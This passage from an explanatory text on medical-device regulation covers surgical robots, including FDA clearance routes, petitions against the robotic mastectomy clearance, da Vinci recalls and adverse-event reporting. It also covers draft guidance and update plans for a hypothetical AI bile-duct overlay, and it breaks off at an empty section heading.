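On 18 February 2026 three officers of a patient-safety group petitioned the FDA to withdraw the mastectomy clearance until completed trials had produced long-term cancer results, and to restore the 2019 and 2021 warnings, which the agency took off its website in 2024 without explanation (Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon, 2026, *Citizen Petition*). They point out that a former FDA official who oversaw such reviews now works for Intuitive, but they offer no evidence that this affected the decision.

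A second *Citizen Petition* (March 2026) accuses the Mayo Clinic of promoting the operation as "FDA-approved" while Mayo was taking part in the trial. Mayo changed the wording to say the device had received clearance. The petition argues that if the FDA can clear a use mid-trial, its ban on promoting devices under investigation is meaningless. It asks for a warning on the label and for the trial to continue until it reaches its planned size.

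Even at its planned size, the trial would have been too small to answer the main question. Suppose cancer returns within five years in 4% of women after open surgery (an invented figure). Ruling out a rise to 8% would take about 300 patients in each group, and the full trial would have had 102. The petitioners are right that the evidence is missing, but finishing this trial would not have supplied it. A registry of every patient or a much larger trial might do so.

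The FDA does not appear to have decided on the February petition, which congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026) lists as open. Meanwhile, surgeons are operating under the clearance. The first US patient outside a trial had the operation on 9 March 2026, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Leads Robotic Single-Port Mastectomy and Achieves US First* (2026). By 1 October, the *Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy Adoption Tracker* (2026) listed confirmed operations at six hospitals since the clearance, and in November AZoRobotics' *Mount Sinai Performs New York City’s First Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy* (2026) reported another. The trial's last follow-up is due in 2031.

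## Submitting the evidence to regulators

The FDA could clear robotic mastectomy without data on recurrence because it was answering a narrower question than whether the operation treats cancer as well as open surgery. The gallbladder robot's maker will face the same gap, because its top claim compares the robot with laparoscopy, while the FDA may only ask how the robot compares with another robot. Both the FDA's question and the evidence needed to answer it depend on the route to market.

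### Choosing a US route

The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III. The da Vinci and its US competitors are in class II, the middle one. Agler outlines the main routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to that one, called the predicate |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus special controls written for the new type, are enough to make it safe and effective |
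| Premarket approval (PMA) | The risk is high | The device itself is safe and effective |

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use and the same technology as the predicate. The technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The gallbladder robot's arms would probably pass this test against a da Vinci. The headset might pass too, since the question about any display is whether the surgeon sees accurately and without delay. The bile duct overlay is a harder case, because it raises questions that don't arise for a da Vinci without one, such as whether software can recognise a duct and whether surgeons notice when it fails. If the software also placed the clips, the FDA might not accept the robot as class II. Agler warns that adding autonomy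 can move a class II device into PMA.

The maker can't avoid review by calling the overlay advice. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it meets four conditions, including that it does not process medical images. The overlay fails that condition because it works entirely from the endoscope's images.

Before filing, the maker can ask the FDA about the regulatory route through a "pre-submission". It sends questions and gets written feedback within 70 days, or five days before a meeting if that is sooner. Learning at this stage that the overlay needs a study of surgeons costs less than learning it after the robot is finished.

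### What a da Vinci file contains

On 16 January 2026 the FDA cleared a change to the da Vinci SP, the single-incision model. Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098); da Vinci E-200 Generator* (2026) reproduces the summary. Intuitive had replaced another company's electrosurgical generator and its separate monitor with a generator of its own that does both jobs. The permitted uses stayed the same. The predicates were the previous da Vinci SP and the previous version of the generator.

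Intuitive bench-tested the software, cybersecurity, electrical safety and the connections between the parts. It then simulated operations on pigs and ran a human factors evaluation. It submitted no data from patients, and the FDA cleared the change in 63 days.

The FDA regulates the da Vinci as an endoscope accessory, under a regulation that also covers battery boxes and the blocks that patients bite on during an endoscopy. The regulation contains no special controls for surgical robots. The clearance letter still refers to devices sold before 28 May 1976, when the modern US device law took effect. Each predicate, the earlier device that a new one is compared with, has its own predicate, and the chain must end at a device from before that date or at one that the FDA has since placed in a lower class.

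Another 510(k) clearance in the da Vinci line, from December 2020, let Intuitive's technicians read a robot's logs over a network (summarised in Innolitics, 2020). Intuitive supported the submission with bench tests alone, including tests of radio interference in a mock operating room. The connection gave no control over the instruments, so the clearance would be a poor precedent for the gallbladder robot's remote option.

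A maker can also use a 510(k) to change what it may claim about an unchanged machine. In one file on Innolitics, Intuitive added an operation for severe weakness of the windpipe to the label of the da Vinci X and Xi. In another, it asked to remove a precaution about cancer outcomes as it applied to prostate removal, using a retrospective study of patients' records to argue that survival was no worse with the robot.

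The same kind of evidence misled surgeons about cervical cancer before the LACC trial. The conclusion may well be right here, because prostate cancer usually progresses slowly and the two operations are different. But any bias in how surgeons chose their patients will also affect a label based on records.

### Is equivalence enough?

Critics of the 510(k) route say that it clears devices on too little clinical data. The 2024 review of robots by Lee, Baker and colleagues found that 30 of 49 had come to market without any clinical data. Safety can also decline gradually along a chain of predicates. Suppose each new version could have an injury rate 5% higher than the last without the tests detecting it. After ten versions the rate could be 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every comparison had found the two devices equivalent. This is a worst case, because in practice some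 versions are better than their predecessors.

For gallbladder removal, the choice of comparator matters more than drift. A robot that exactly matches the da Vinci is legally equivalent to it, but if the Medicare records on bile duct injuries are accurate, it would also cause two or three times as many of these injuries as laparoscopy does. The safety case's top claim therefore requires more than a 510(k) does.

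The case for the route is that a trial for every change would cost a lot and reveal little. If the new electrosurgical generator burned one patient in 500, there would be a 90% chance that a trial of 50 patients had no burns. Engineers who fire the generator thousands of times on the bench, with every instrument it fits, are far more likely to find the fault. Requiring trials would also discourage makers from replacing parts that work badly.

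This argument is strong for generators and weaker for anything that affects healing or judgement. The force-feedback study had only 53 patients, but it found bleeding that Intuitive's bench, animal and simulated-use tests had missed. A small clinical study can therefore be worth requiring when bench tests cannot show the harm in question. The bile duct overlay is such a case because it is meant to change where surgeons cut.

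The FDA has moved slowly on guidance for 510(k) submissions. In September 2023 it published three drafts, on the choice of predicates, the use of clinical data and implants, as Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents* reports. The one on clinical data was still in preparation when the agency drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In December 2025 AdvaMed, the trade association for large device makers, asked the agency to withdraw a group of drafts that included 510(k) documents. It cited a presidential order to remove ten rules or guidance documents for each new one, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals.

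The FDA also faces pressure to keep its reviews rigorous. It held a public meeting during talks on renewing the fees that makers pay for reviews. By its record, participants supported keeping requirements for randomised trials for PMA and De Novo devices, and worried about conflicts of interest among outside reviewers. The February 2026 petition against the mastectomy clearance, hosted by Northeastern University School of Law (2026), calls for an internal review of how the FDA came to grant it.

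### Two robots that needed a new category

MIRA, made by Virtual Incision, is a miniature robot that mounts on the operating table and goes inside the abdomen. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* (2024) reproduces the FDA order that authorised the robot through the De Novo pathway on 23 February 2024. By law, the FDA has 120 days to make such a decision. It took 318 days from receiving the request, though it may have spent some of that time waiting for answers from the company.

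The permitted use is narrow. Surgeons may use MIRA to free the colon from the tissue around it during minimally invasive surgery, in adults at least 5 feet tall who weigh at least 100 pounds. The order then sets 15 special controls, which include:

- tests on patients and on animals, with reports of conversions to open surgery and of injuries from the device
- human factors testing, and a training programme that covers emergencies
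- sales only to hospitals that run the training programme and make sure every user has completed it
- a label stating that nobody has evaluated the device for cancer outcomes
- a yearly report to the FDA on complaints, injuries and changes to the device.

If a hospital asked the gallbladder robot's maker for a half-length training course, the maker could answer that the rule on sales forbids it. The da Vinci's regulation has no such rule, so two companies selling robots to the same hospital can have different legal duties on training only because they came to market by different routes.

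The cancer statement is an awkward compromise. Surgeons often remove part of the colon because of cancer, so many of MIRA's patients will have the disease that the label excludes. But the order lets the FDA change the statement if the company submits clinical data, which gives the company a reason to collect that data.

Virtual Incision also has to run a study after release, because its first study included few patients from some groups, such as African American and Asian patients. The new study has to show that the robot performs no worse in these groups. The company must enrol the first patient within a year of the study plan's approval and the last within four years. Until then, surgeons will have less evidence for operating on these patients than on others.

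The FDA also authorized Johnson & Johnson's Ottava through De Novo. A De Novo order also classifies later devices of the same type, so a rival with arms built into its operating table could cite Ottava as its predicate in a 510(k), though it would also have to meet the special controls for that type. The gallbladder robot has a separate patient cart and is not inserted whole into the body, so neither Ottava nor MIRA is an obvious match. Versius, which first reached the US market through De Novo in October 2024 for gallbladder removal in adults, is closer.

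### Permission to study patients

Before any of this, the maker has to operate on patients with a robot that isn't yet approved for sale. This requires an investigational device exemption and approval from an ethics committee, unless the study poses no significant risk, in which case the committee's approval is enough. A maker in doubt about the risk can ask for a formal ruling, which takes 90 days according to Agler's slides. A robot that can sever a bile duct clearly poses a significant risk, so its maker doesn't need to ask.

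FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) mentions allegations that researchers were studying robotic mastectomy without the oversight that the law requires. Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically-assisted surgical devices* reports that, at the time, the agency also required an investigational device exemption for studies of robots to prevent or treat other cancers. Intuitive had an exemption for its own trial in women having preventive mastectomies, according to RAPS's *FDA updates safety communication*.

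The gallbladder robot's first study would also need a rule for stopping early. Suppose the maker plans 300 operations and will stop after two major bile duct injuries. If the robot is as safe as laparoscopy, with an injury rate of 0.2%, the rule has a 12% chance of stopping the study. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is 80%. Stopping after one injury would raise the chance to 95% at the 1% rate, but also to 45% at the 0.2% rate. The maker could pause after the first injury to review the recording, and stop after the second.

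### The draft guidance of September 2026

For most of the da Vinci's history, the FDA had no guidance document about surgical robots. The draft released in late September 2026 appears to be the first formal one from its device centre, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). Its 50 pages describe what a submission should contain. The topics include stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026).

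Most of these topics match a branch of the gallbladder robot's claim. Motion control is a helpful inclusion because the international standard for surgical robots has no test methods for accuracy. For latency, the maker should report the whole delay between the surgeon moving a hand and seeing the result. If the headset is wireless, the maker also needs to show how the picture is affected when other equipment in the room uses the same frequencies.

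The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It leaves out autonomous robots, remotely operated ones, and catheter robots that place devices inside the body, though the FDA notes that some of its advice may be relevant to remote and autonomous systems. Remote here means that the console is not in the same operating room as the patient. Delay doesn't affect this classification, so a console next door counts as remote even if the network adds only a hundredth of a millisecond.

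The dividing line still makes some sense, because a surgeon in the room can reach the patient in seconds if the robot fails, while a surgeon next door may not know that anything has happened. But the gallbladder robot falls on both sides of the line. The simplest plan is to submit the local version first, with the remote option disabled, and to study the remote option separately under an investigational exemption. The maker would then have to prove that nobody can switch on the remote option in the local version.

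The FDA (2015) foresaw both telesurgery and fully autonomous surgery in a discussion paper. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US health research agency, has since announced up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes.

### Comments and a workshop

Finalising the draft is among the FDA's top priorities for the year to September 2027, according to MedTech Dive's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

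RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the guidance's cybersecurity requirements, bring it into line with the agency's other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation. A shorter cybersecurity section would spare makers from following two versions of the same advice, but makers of connected devices would still have the cybersecurity duties Congress set in law.

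Struck (2026) reports in *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device* that AdvaMed wrote to the FDA on 23 November to ask for a more risk-based and less prescriptive document. Makers of robots operated through a headset have reason to agree, because a test designed around a closed viewer might not suit a headset. But prescribed tests would make different makers' accuracy figures comparable.

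The FDA took up the excluded systems at its workshop on 2 and 3 December. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop as a forum for makers, clinicians and patients to share their experience. The programme covered terminology, the main technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and what future policy should consider. RAPS reported that the workshop focused on safety and on the promise of autonomous and remotely operated systems, and that developments in several fields were speeding up autonomy. Because the FDA is still discussing terminology, it is probably some way from draft guidance, so the maker of a remote robot will have to settle its evidence with FDA reviewers case by case.

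### Where the AI functions fit

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. MedTech Dive reported that it was on the agency's second-tier list for the previous year, to be finished if resources allowed. It has now moved to the top list. The FDA marks such documents "not for implementation", but a maker can still use this one to see what reviewers are likely to ask. It covers how the model works, where its data came from, how well it performs in different groups of patients, and how the maker will monitor its performance after release.

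Much of this overlaps with other rules, which is industry's main complaint. In RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, AdvaMed argues that a draft on AI does not fully acknowledge existing rules on risk management and quality systems. Surgeons have a different worry. The draft paper for SAGES, the American society whose members include many laparoscopic surgeons, argues that device rules were designed for products with fixed functions, and that regulators often rely on technical benchmarks that may mean little for patients. One such benchmark is the share of duct pixels that an overlay colours correctly.

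The FDA has finalised its advice on one point, the plans for updating an AI model that a maker agrees with the agency in advance. It is unclear whether the agency has enough reviewers for the rest. According to the FDA's minutes, participants at a 2026 meeting asked whether it had the resources to evaluate complex AI.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. The paper covers risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) explains that it is neither policy nor draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October.

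The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious an error could be. The overlay is not generative, but later functions might be. Software that drafts the operation note for a surgeon to correct would rank low on both scales. A voice assistant in the headset that answers questions about the patient's allergies also does not act on its own, but a wrong answer could kill the patient.

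Such an assistant would probably run on another company's model, which that company could change at any time. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA asked for views on a voluntary file in which model developers could give it confidential information for reviewers to consult. The robot's maker, the party that knows least about the model, would still have to show that its own device is safe, so it would do well to secure a fixed version of the model by contract.

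### Europe, Britain and China

Approval in one jurisdiction does not carry over to another, even for the same instrument. Intuitive announced European clearance for the da Vinci 5's force feedback on 8 September 2026, about two and a half years after the US clearance (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, private organisations called notified bodies, which governments designate, assess the maker's documents and quality system. The maker then puts a CE mark on the device. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, a reasoned review of the clinical data. The maker may rely on data from an equivalent device if it shows that the two match technically, biologically and clinically, and that it has enough access to the other device's data. A US maker can build a 510(k) on a rival's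 robot using public information, but a company in Europe that wanted to rely on Intuitive's evidence would have trouble getting it.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, so the overlay would count as high-risk. The maker has to document its data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act specifically requires that the people overseeing a system be able to guard against automation bias, which comes close to requiring evidence for the claim that the surgeon supervises.

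The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed applying less of the Act to medical devices. Anyone planning a European launch should check which dates are law when they file.

Great Britain has its own mark, UKCA, but its regulator, the MHRA, also accepts devices with a CE mark for a transitional period, so a manufacturer can usually sell there with its European certificate. Northern Ireland follows EU rules. NHS hospitals also look to NICE, which advises on which treatments are worth paying for. In April 2025, NICE conditionally recommended 11 surgical robots for use while hospitals collect more data on them.

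China puts robots for keyhole surgery in class III, its highest risk class, and the national regulator, the NMPA, reviews them itself. The maker submits test reports and a clinical evaluation, which can rest on a trial or on a comparison with an equivalent device. The NMPA may accept foreign data, but results from one country's surgeons and patients may not satisfy another country's regulator.

### Matching the claim to the documents

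None of these regulators requires a safety case for a surgical robot, so the maker has to divide its argument among the documents that reviewers expect. The side claim is the easiest part to lose. It sets a limit on the combined error from a delayed image and a misplaced overlay mark, and a reviewer who reads the display and overlay reports separately may never add the two errors together. The maker can state the limit in the hazard analysis and refer to it from both reports.

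| Branch | In a US submission | In a European one |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Bench reports on accuracy, stopping distance and deliberate faults, with the software's hazard analysis | Risk management file, and tests against the robot and software standards |
| Display | Bench reports on delay, resolution and depth, and a wireless test if the headset needs one | The same reports, in the technical documentation |
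| Remote link | An application for an investigational exemption, then a marketing submission with the security plan and list of software components | Link tests, and instructions that state the minimum network |
| AI overlay | Description of the model and its data, results by patient group, and any plan for updates | The same, plus the AI Act's documents on data and human oversight once they apply |
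| Surgeon | Human factors report, training programme and labelling | Usability engineering file and instructions for use |
| Clinical outcome | Clinical study report, and a plan for a study after release if the FDA requires one | Clinical evaluation report, and a plan for clinical follow-up |

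## Monitoring and updating the device after release

By the time a regulator lets the maker sell the gallbladder robot, surgeons may have used it on only 300 patients, too few to reveal a rare injury. In its first full year on sale, 100 hospitals might do 12,500 operations with it. If the robot seriously injures one patient in 200, that would be about 60 injuries. The maker will learn of most of these injuries only if hospitals report them.

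### How a malfunction becomes a public report

Suppose the tip of an instrument snaps off inside a patient and the surgeon picks it out with forceps. A nurse tells the maker's representative, who records a complaint. If the hospital sends the broken instrument back, the maker's staff examine it. They also decide whether they have to report the event to the FDA.

US rules require a maker to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. The maker has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA then publishes the report in its MAUDE database without the patient's name.

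Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Patients and individual surgeons or nurses may file reports, but no federal rule requires them to. So the public may learn of the broken tip only if someone in the operating room tells the maker.

A maker often files a report before it knows the cause of an event, and filing is not an admission of fault. Sometimes there is no single cause. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) examines one such report in detail. During a heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team couldn't clear. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation ran very long, the gas that held the body cavity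 open escaped, and the patient was harmed. The researchers also blame poor training in handling such faults.

AI functions make it harder to decide what counts as a malfunction. Under the US rules, a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A snapped instrument clearly fits that definition, but if the gallbladder robot's specification allows the overlay to miss 5% of bile ducts, the maker could argue that a single miss is within specification and need not be reported. The maker should decide before release which errors it will report. These could include every time the overlay marks the wrong duct when the surgeon is about to cut, whether or not the surgeon notices.

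### Fourteen years of reports

Alemzadeh and colleagues wrote software to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots and their instruments. US surgeons did about 1,745,000 robotic operations in that time. Makers and distributors filed 98% of the reports.

The total includes 144 deaths (1.4%), 1,391 injuries (13.1%) and 8,061 malfunctions (75.9%). The other 1,028 reports had a different label or none. The researchers found 160 reports labeled "malfunction" or "other" that described an injury to a patient, so the labels are not reliable.

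| Type of failure | Reports | Share of all reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 |
| Electric arcing, or burns and holes in instrument tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved, switched on or off, or stopped working without a command | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 |
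| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as damaged cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 1 |

(Some reports belong in more than one row. The paper's abstract gives 8.6% for the third row, but its results give 10.1%.)

System errors and picture problems make up only 7.4% of the reports but led to 59% of the 780 conversions to another technique. A maker that ranked these failures by number of reports would start with damaged cables instead. Similarly, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* that software failures were under 10% of the reported problems with hip robots but 43% of those that made surgeons finish by hand.

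From 2007 on, the rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly level at 83.4 per 100,000 operations, or about one in 1,200. That rate includes harm from surgery in general as well as harm from the robot. Of 410 injury reports reviewed from before 2013, 62% involved a device malfunction. Of 86 death reports, half listed the ordinary risks of surgery as the cause, 7% listed a mistake by the surgeon or staff, and 31% listed no cause.

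Reported deaths also varied by type of operation, and were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (52.2 against 5.7 per 100,000). The gallbladder robot's maker would therefore want figures for gallbladder removal alone. The researchers found 118 reports about gallbladder removal, but they could not tell the type of surgery in 46% of all the reports.

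### What newer counts show

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. The reports included 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations, a combined rate 30% below the rate for 2000 to 2013. A review of litigation that Keenan and colleagues published in July 2026 still relied on the older figures.

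The fall in the injury rate may not be real, because the 15.9 million operations look like a worldwide total, while Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by US operations only, and MAUDE is a US database. If a third of the operations took place where injuries were never reported to the FDA, the rate for the rest would be about 87 per 100,000, slightly above the old figure.

Hsieh and Huang also found that reports of injury were about 30 times as frequent per operation with the single-incision da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi, and reports of death about six times as frequent. Surgeons may use the SP for harder operations or report its problems more diligently because it is newer. The larger ratio for injuries is a reason to suspect a difference in reporting, since a minor injury is easier to overlook than a death. The SP could still be more dangerous, and Hsieh and Huang call for registries to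 check. For the da Vinci 5, their count covers only the first 15 months after FDA clearance, so it is a poor guide to that model.

### Under-reporting and rising counts

If people report only one event in ten, the older rate of 83 injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations becomes about 830, or one operation in 120. The gallbladder robot's top claim allows the device to cause a serious injury in fewer than 100 operations per 100,000. The da Vinci could therefore be within that limit or at about eight times the limit, depending on how many events go unreported. If malfunctions also played a part in 62% of the unreported cases, counting only the cases that involved a malfunction would lower the rate from 830 to about 520 per 100,000, which is still about five times the limit.

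Nobody knows what share of malfunctions, injuries and deaths reaches the MAUDE database. Alemzadeh and colleagues compared the malfunction rate in MAUDE, 0.46% of operations, with the 3% average in studies published by hospitals. That suggests that about one malfunction in six reaches the database, although the hospitals' figures ranged from 0.4% to 8%. The researchers assumed that few injuries and deaths go unreported because the FDA checks that makers comply with reporting rules. But a maker can only report what it hears about, and a hospital may not connect an infection that appears two weeks after surgery with the robot.

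Three quantities determine the number of injury reports:

reports = operations × injury rate × share reported

Doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports. In these invented figures, the number rises from 10 to 20 for a different reason each time.

| | Operations | Injuries per 1,000 | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100,000 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| This year, with more use | 200,000 | 1 | 10% | 20 |
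| This year, with more harm | 100,000 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| This year, with better reporting | 100,000 | 1 | 20% | 20 |

Something like this happened in 2013, when about half of the 14-year total of reports arrived. The same research team had counted 5,374 reports up to the end of 2012, according to *Study questions safety of popular robotic surgical device* (Carr, 2014). In 2012 Intuitive had changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and early in 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Two-thirds of the injury reports since 2000 also arrived in 2013. Yet the injury rate stayed level when the researchers dated each injury by the year of the operation, so many of those reports must have concerned operations in earlier years.

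The gallbladder robot's maker can count operations using data from the robots. To estimate the share of injuries that hospitals report, it could pay independent reviewers to read the notes of every operation at 20 hospitals. If they found 40 injuries and the hospitals had reported 10 of them, the share would be 25%. The maker could repeat the review each year to see whether reporting had changed.

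### A broken screw and a silent test

In a recall, the maker may take the device away, send a technician to repair it, or just send new instructions. The FDA puts a recall in class I if the device could well cause serious injury or death, and in class II if any harm is likely to be temporary or serious harm is unlikely.

In each arm of a da Vinci X or Xi, a ball screw slides the instrument into and out of the patient. Intuitive's *Action corrective urgente sur dispositif médical* (2023), a letter to French hospitals, describes a case in which this screw broke and the instrument's carriage moved uncontrollably. The screw failed after damage to the mount that holds the cannula, the tube through the body wall. No patient was harmed, but Intuitive warned that such a movement could, in rare cases, tear a major blood vessel and kill the patient.

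Intuitive then checked friction readings from routine maintenance to find other arms at risk. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Xi Surgical System* (2023), the January 2023 recall covered nine units. Intuitive committed to replacing the affected arms and adding the same friction analysis to its maintenance test, so that technicians would find any arm that became vulnerable later.

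This was a sensible response to one event, but it didn't work because a software error kept technicians from seeing whether an arm had passed or failed, so arms that failed stayed in use. In November 2025, almost three years after the first letters, Intuitive told hospitals to stop using the affected systems immediately. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) lists 219 units.

A maintenance test is a risk control, and a maker has to check it like any other. Anyone who had run this test on an arm with a deliberately bent screw and watched the technician's display would have seen that the warning was missing. The gallbladder robot's maker should likewise test each of its own checks with a deliberate fault, including the monitor that hides doubtful bile duct marks.

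Another problem with the cannula mount was reported in April 2026. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) covers 2,781 units in which the six screws that hold the mount may break over time. If all six break during an operation, the mount can come off and the instrument's tip may move unexpectedly. Intuitive's *da Vinci X, Xi Systems Cannula Mount Screws Breakage* (2026) reports one serious incident and allows hospitals to keep using the robots while they wait for a repair, provided they check the mount by hand before each operation. It does not mention the earlier ball screw failures.

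Letting hospitals keep using the 2,781 units may well have been right, since withdrawing them would have postponed many operations. But the main protection is then a nurse's check of the mount, so the maker needs evidence that nurses can feel when a mount is loose. A small trial in which nurses check a mix of secure and loosened mounts would provide that evidence.

### Five reports about a stapler

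The da Vinci's SureForm 30 stapler closes a blood vessel with rows of staples and cuts it. Surgeons choose a cartridge to suit the tissue. The grey cartridge, with 2 mm staples, is for very thin tissue. According to MedTech Dive, Intuitive received four reports of bleeding between January 2024 and January 2026 after the grey cartridge left an incomplete line of staples. In December 2025, Intuitive also received a report that a patient had died during surgery.

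Intuitive wrote to hospitals on 11 March 2026 and asked them to stop using its 8 mm SureForm 30 Gray stapler cartridges. The FDA published an early alert a week later and announced on 5 May that the recall was class I, according to the FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* (2026). The cause was still under investigation that month, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Intuitive Surgical 8 mm SureForm 30 Gray Reloads* (2026).

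More than two years passed between the first report and the letter. Every surgical stapler sometimes misfires, so a few reports are hard to tell from the usual number. Suppose, for illustration, that a maker expects two such reports over two years from ordinary failures. By chance alone, it would receive three or more about a third of the time and five or more about 5% of the time, so the count would not have stood out until it reached about five. A death is reason enough to investigate, even if the number of reports is not unusual.

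The robot had indicated that the stapler had fired completely, so the surgeons had good reason to expect a sealed vessel.

### Agreeing software changes in advance

Updating the gallbladder robot's software can remove a hazard or add one, as two recalls of the da Vinci 5 show. The recall over the viewer's outdated firmware covered 47 consoles, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026). Until a technician came, a surgeon who lost the whole picture had to stop the instruments by taking their head out of the viewer. The other recall affected 12 consoles, on which a new software version could make information disappear from the external monitors, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1428-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026).

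In the US, a maker normally needs a new 510(k) if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. An AI function that improves with more data might need one after every retraining. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new submission.

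The FDA's guidance asks for three parts. For the bile duct overlay, they might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Contents for the overlay (invented) |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the same kind of model on recordings from more hospitals, or adapt it to the maker's next endoscope |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Use recordings from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new model may miss no more than 5% of ducts overall, and no more than the original model in inflamed or badly scarred patients. Release it to five hospitals first, with a way to restore the old version |
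| Assessment of their impact | The benefits and risks of each change, of all the changes together, and of surgeons checking the mark less often |

The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use it to turn the overlay into software that places clips. The FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. If a new model fails the agreed tests, the maker can't lower the threshold and release it anyway. The FDA also expects the labelling to tell users that the software may change under the plan.

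Moon Surgical has an authorised update plan for Maestro, the robot that moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in view. This approach suits instrument recognition because engineers know exactly which instrument is in each test picture, and a surgeon notices at once if the camera follows the wrong one. Engineers don't know exactly where a buried bile duct is in a test picture, and a surgeon wouldn't notice at once if the overlay marked it in the wrong place, so the overlay's plan needs stricter tests than Maestro's.

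The protocol compares each new model with the original because small losses can add up over a series of updates, as they can along a chain of 510(k) predicates. The maker also needs fresh test recordings for each update.

### What a new overlay model reopens

Even if a new model is more accurate on average, the maker has to measure again how many of its errors surgeons catch. Suppose the old model missed 50 ducts in 1,000 operations and the new one misses 30, but 20 of those 30 are ducts that the old model marked correctly. Surgeons have learned to trust the mark in cases like those 20, so they are less likely to catch the new errors.

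The other branches of the safety case need at least a look.

| Branch | What a new overlay model could change |
|---|---|
| Machine | Nothing, if the model runs on its own computer. If it shares one with the arms' software, a larger model could slow the control loop, and the stopping tests have to be run again |
| Display | A slower model draws the mark later, which uses up part of the limit on combined error |
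| Remote link | Compression blurs fine detail, so the model needs testing on compressed pictures too |
| AI overlay | All the accuracy results, including those for each group of patients |
| Surgeon | The share of errors that surgeons catch, and any training that shows examples of the old model's errors |
| Clinical outcome | Injury figures from the old model no longer describe the device on sale |

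The clinical branch limits how often the maker can usefully update the device. With 12,500 operations a year and the laparoscopic injury rate of 0.2%, a version that lasts three months would see about six major bile duct injuries. Suppose the maker investigates any version with 12 or more, which would happen less than 3% of the time if the injury rate had not changed. If a new model doubled the injury rate, this rule would catch it only about 60% of the time. With one update a year and a similar false alarm rate, the maker would catch it about 98% of the time. Frequent small updates could therefore improve the overlay's performance on recordings while leaving the maker unable to tell whether patients are safer.

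Urgent fixes are an exception. If a model marks the wrong duct whenever a surgeon uses a certain dye, the maker should immediately switch off the overlay for operations that use that dye, then correct the model.

### What the robot's own logs could add

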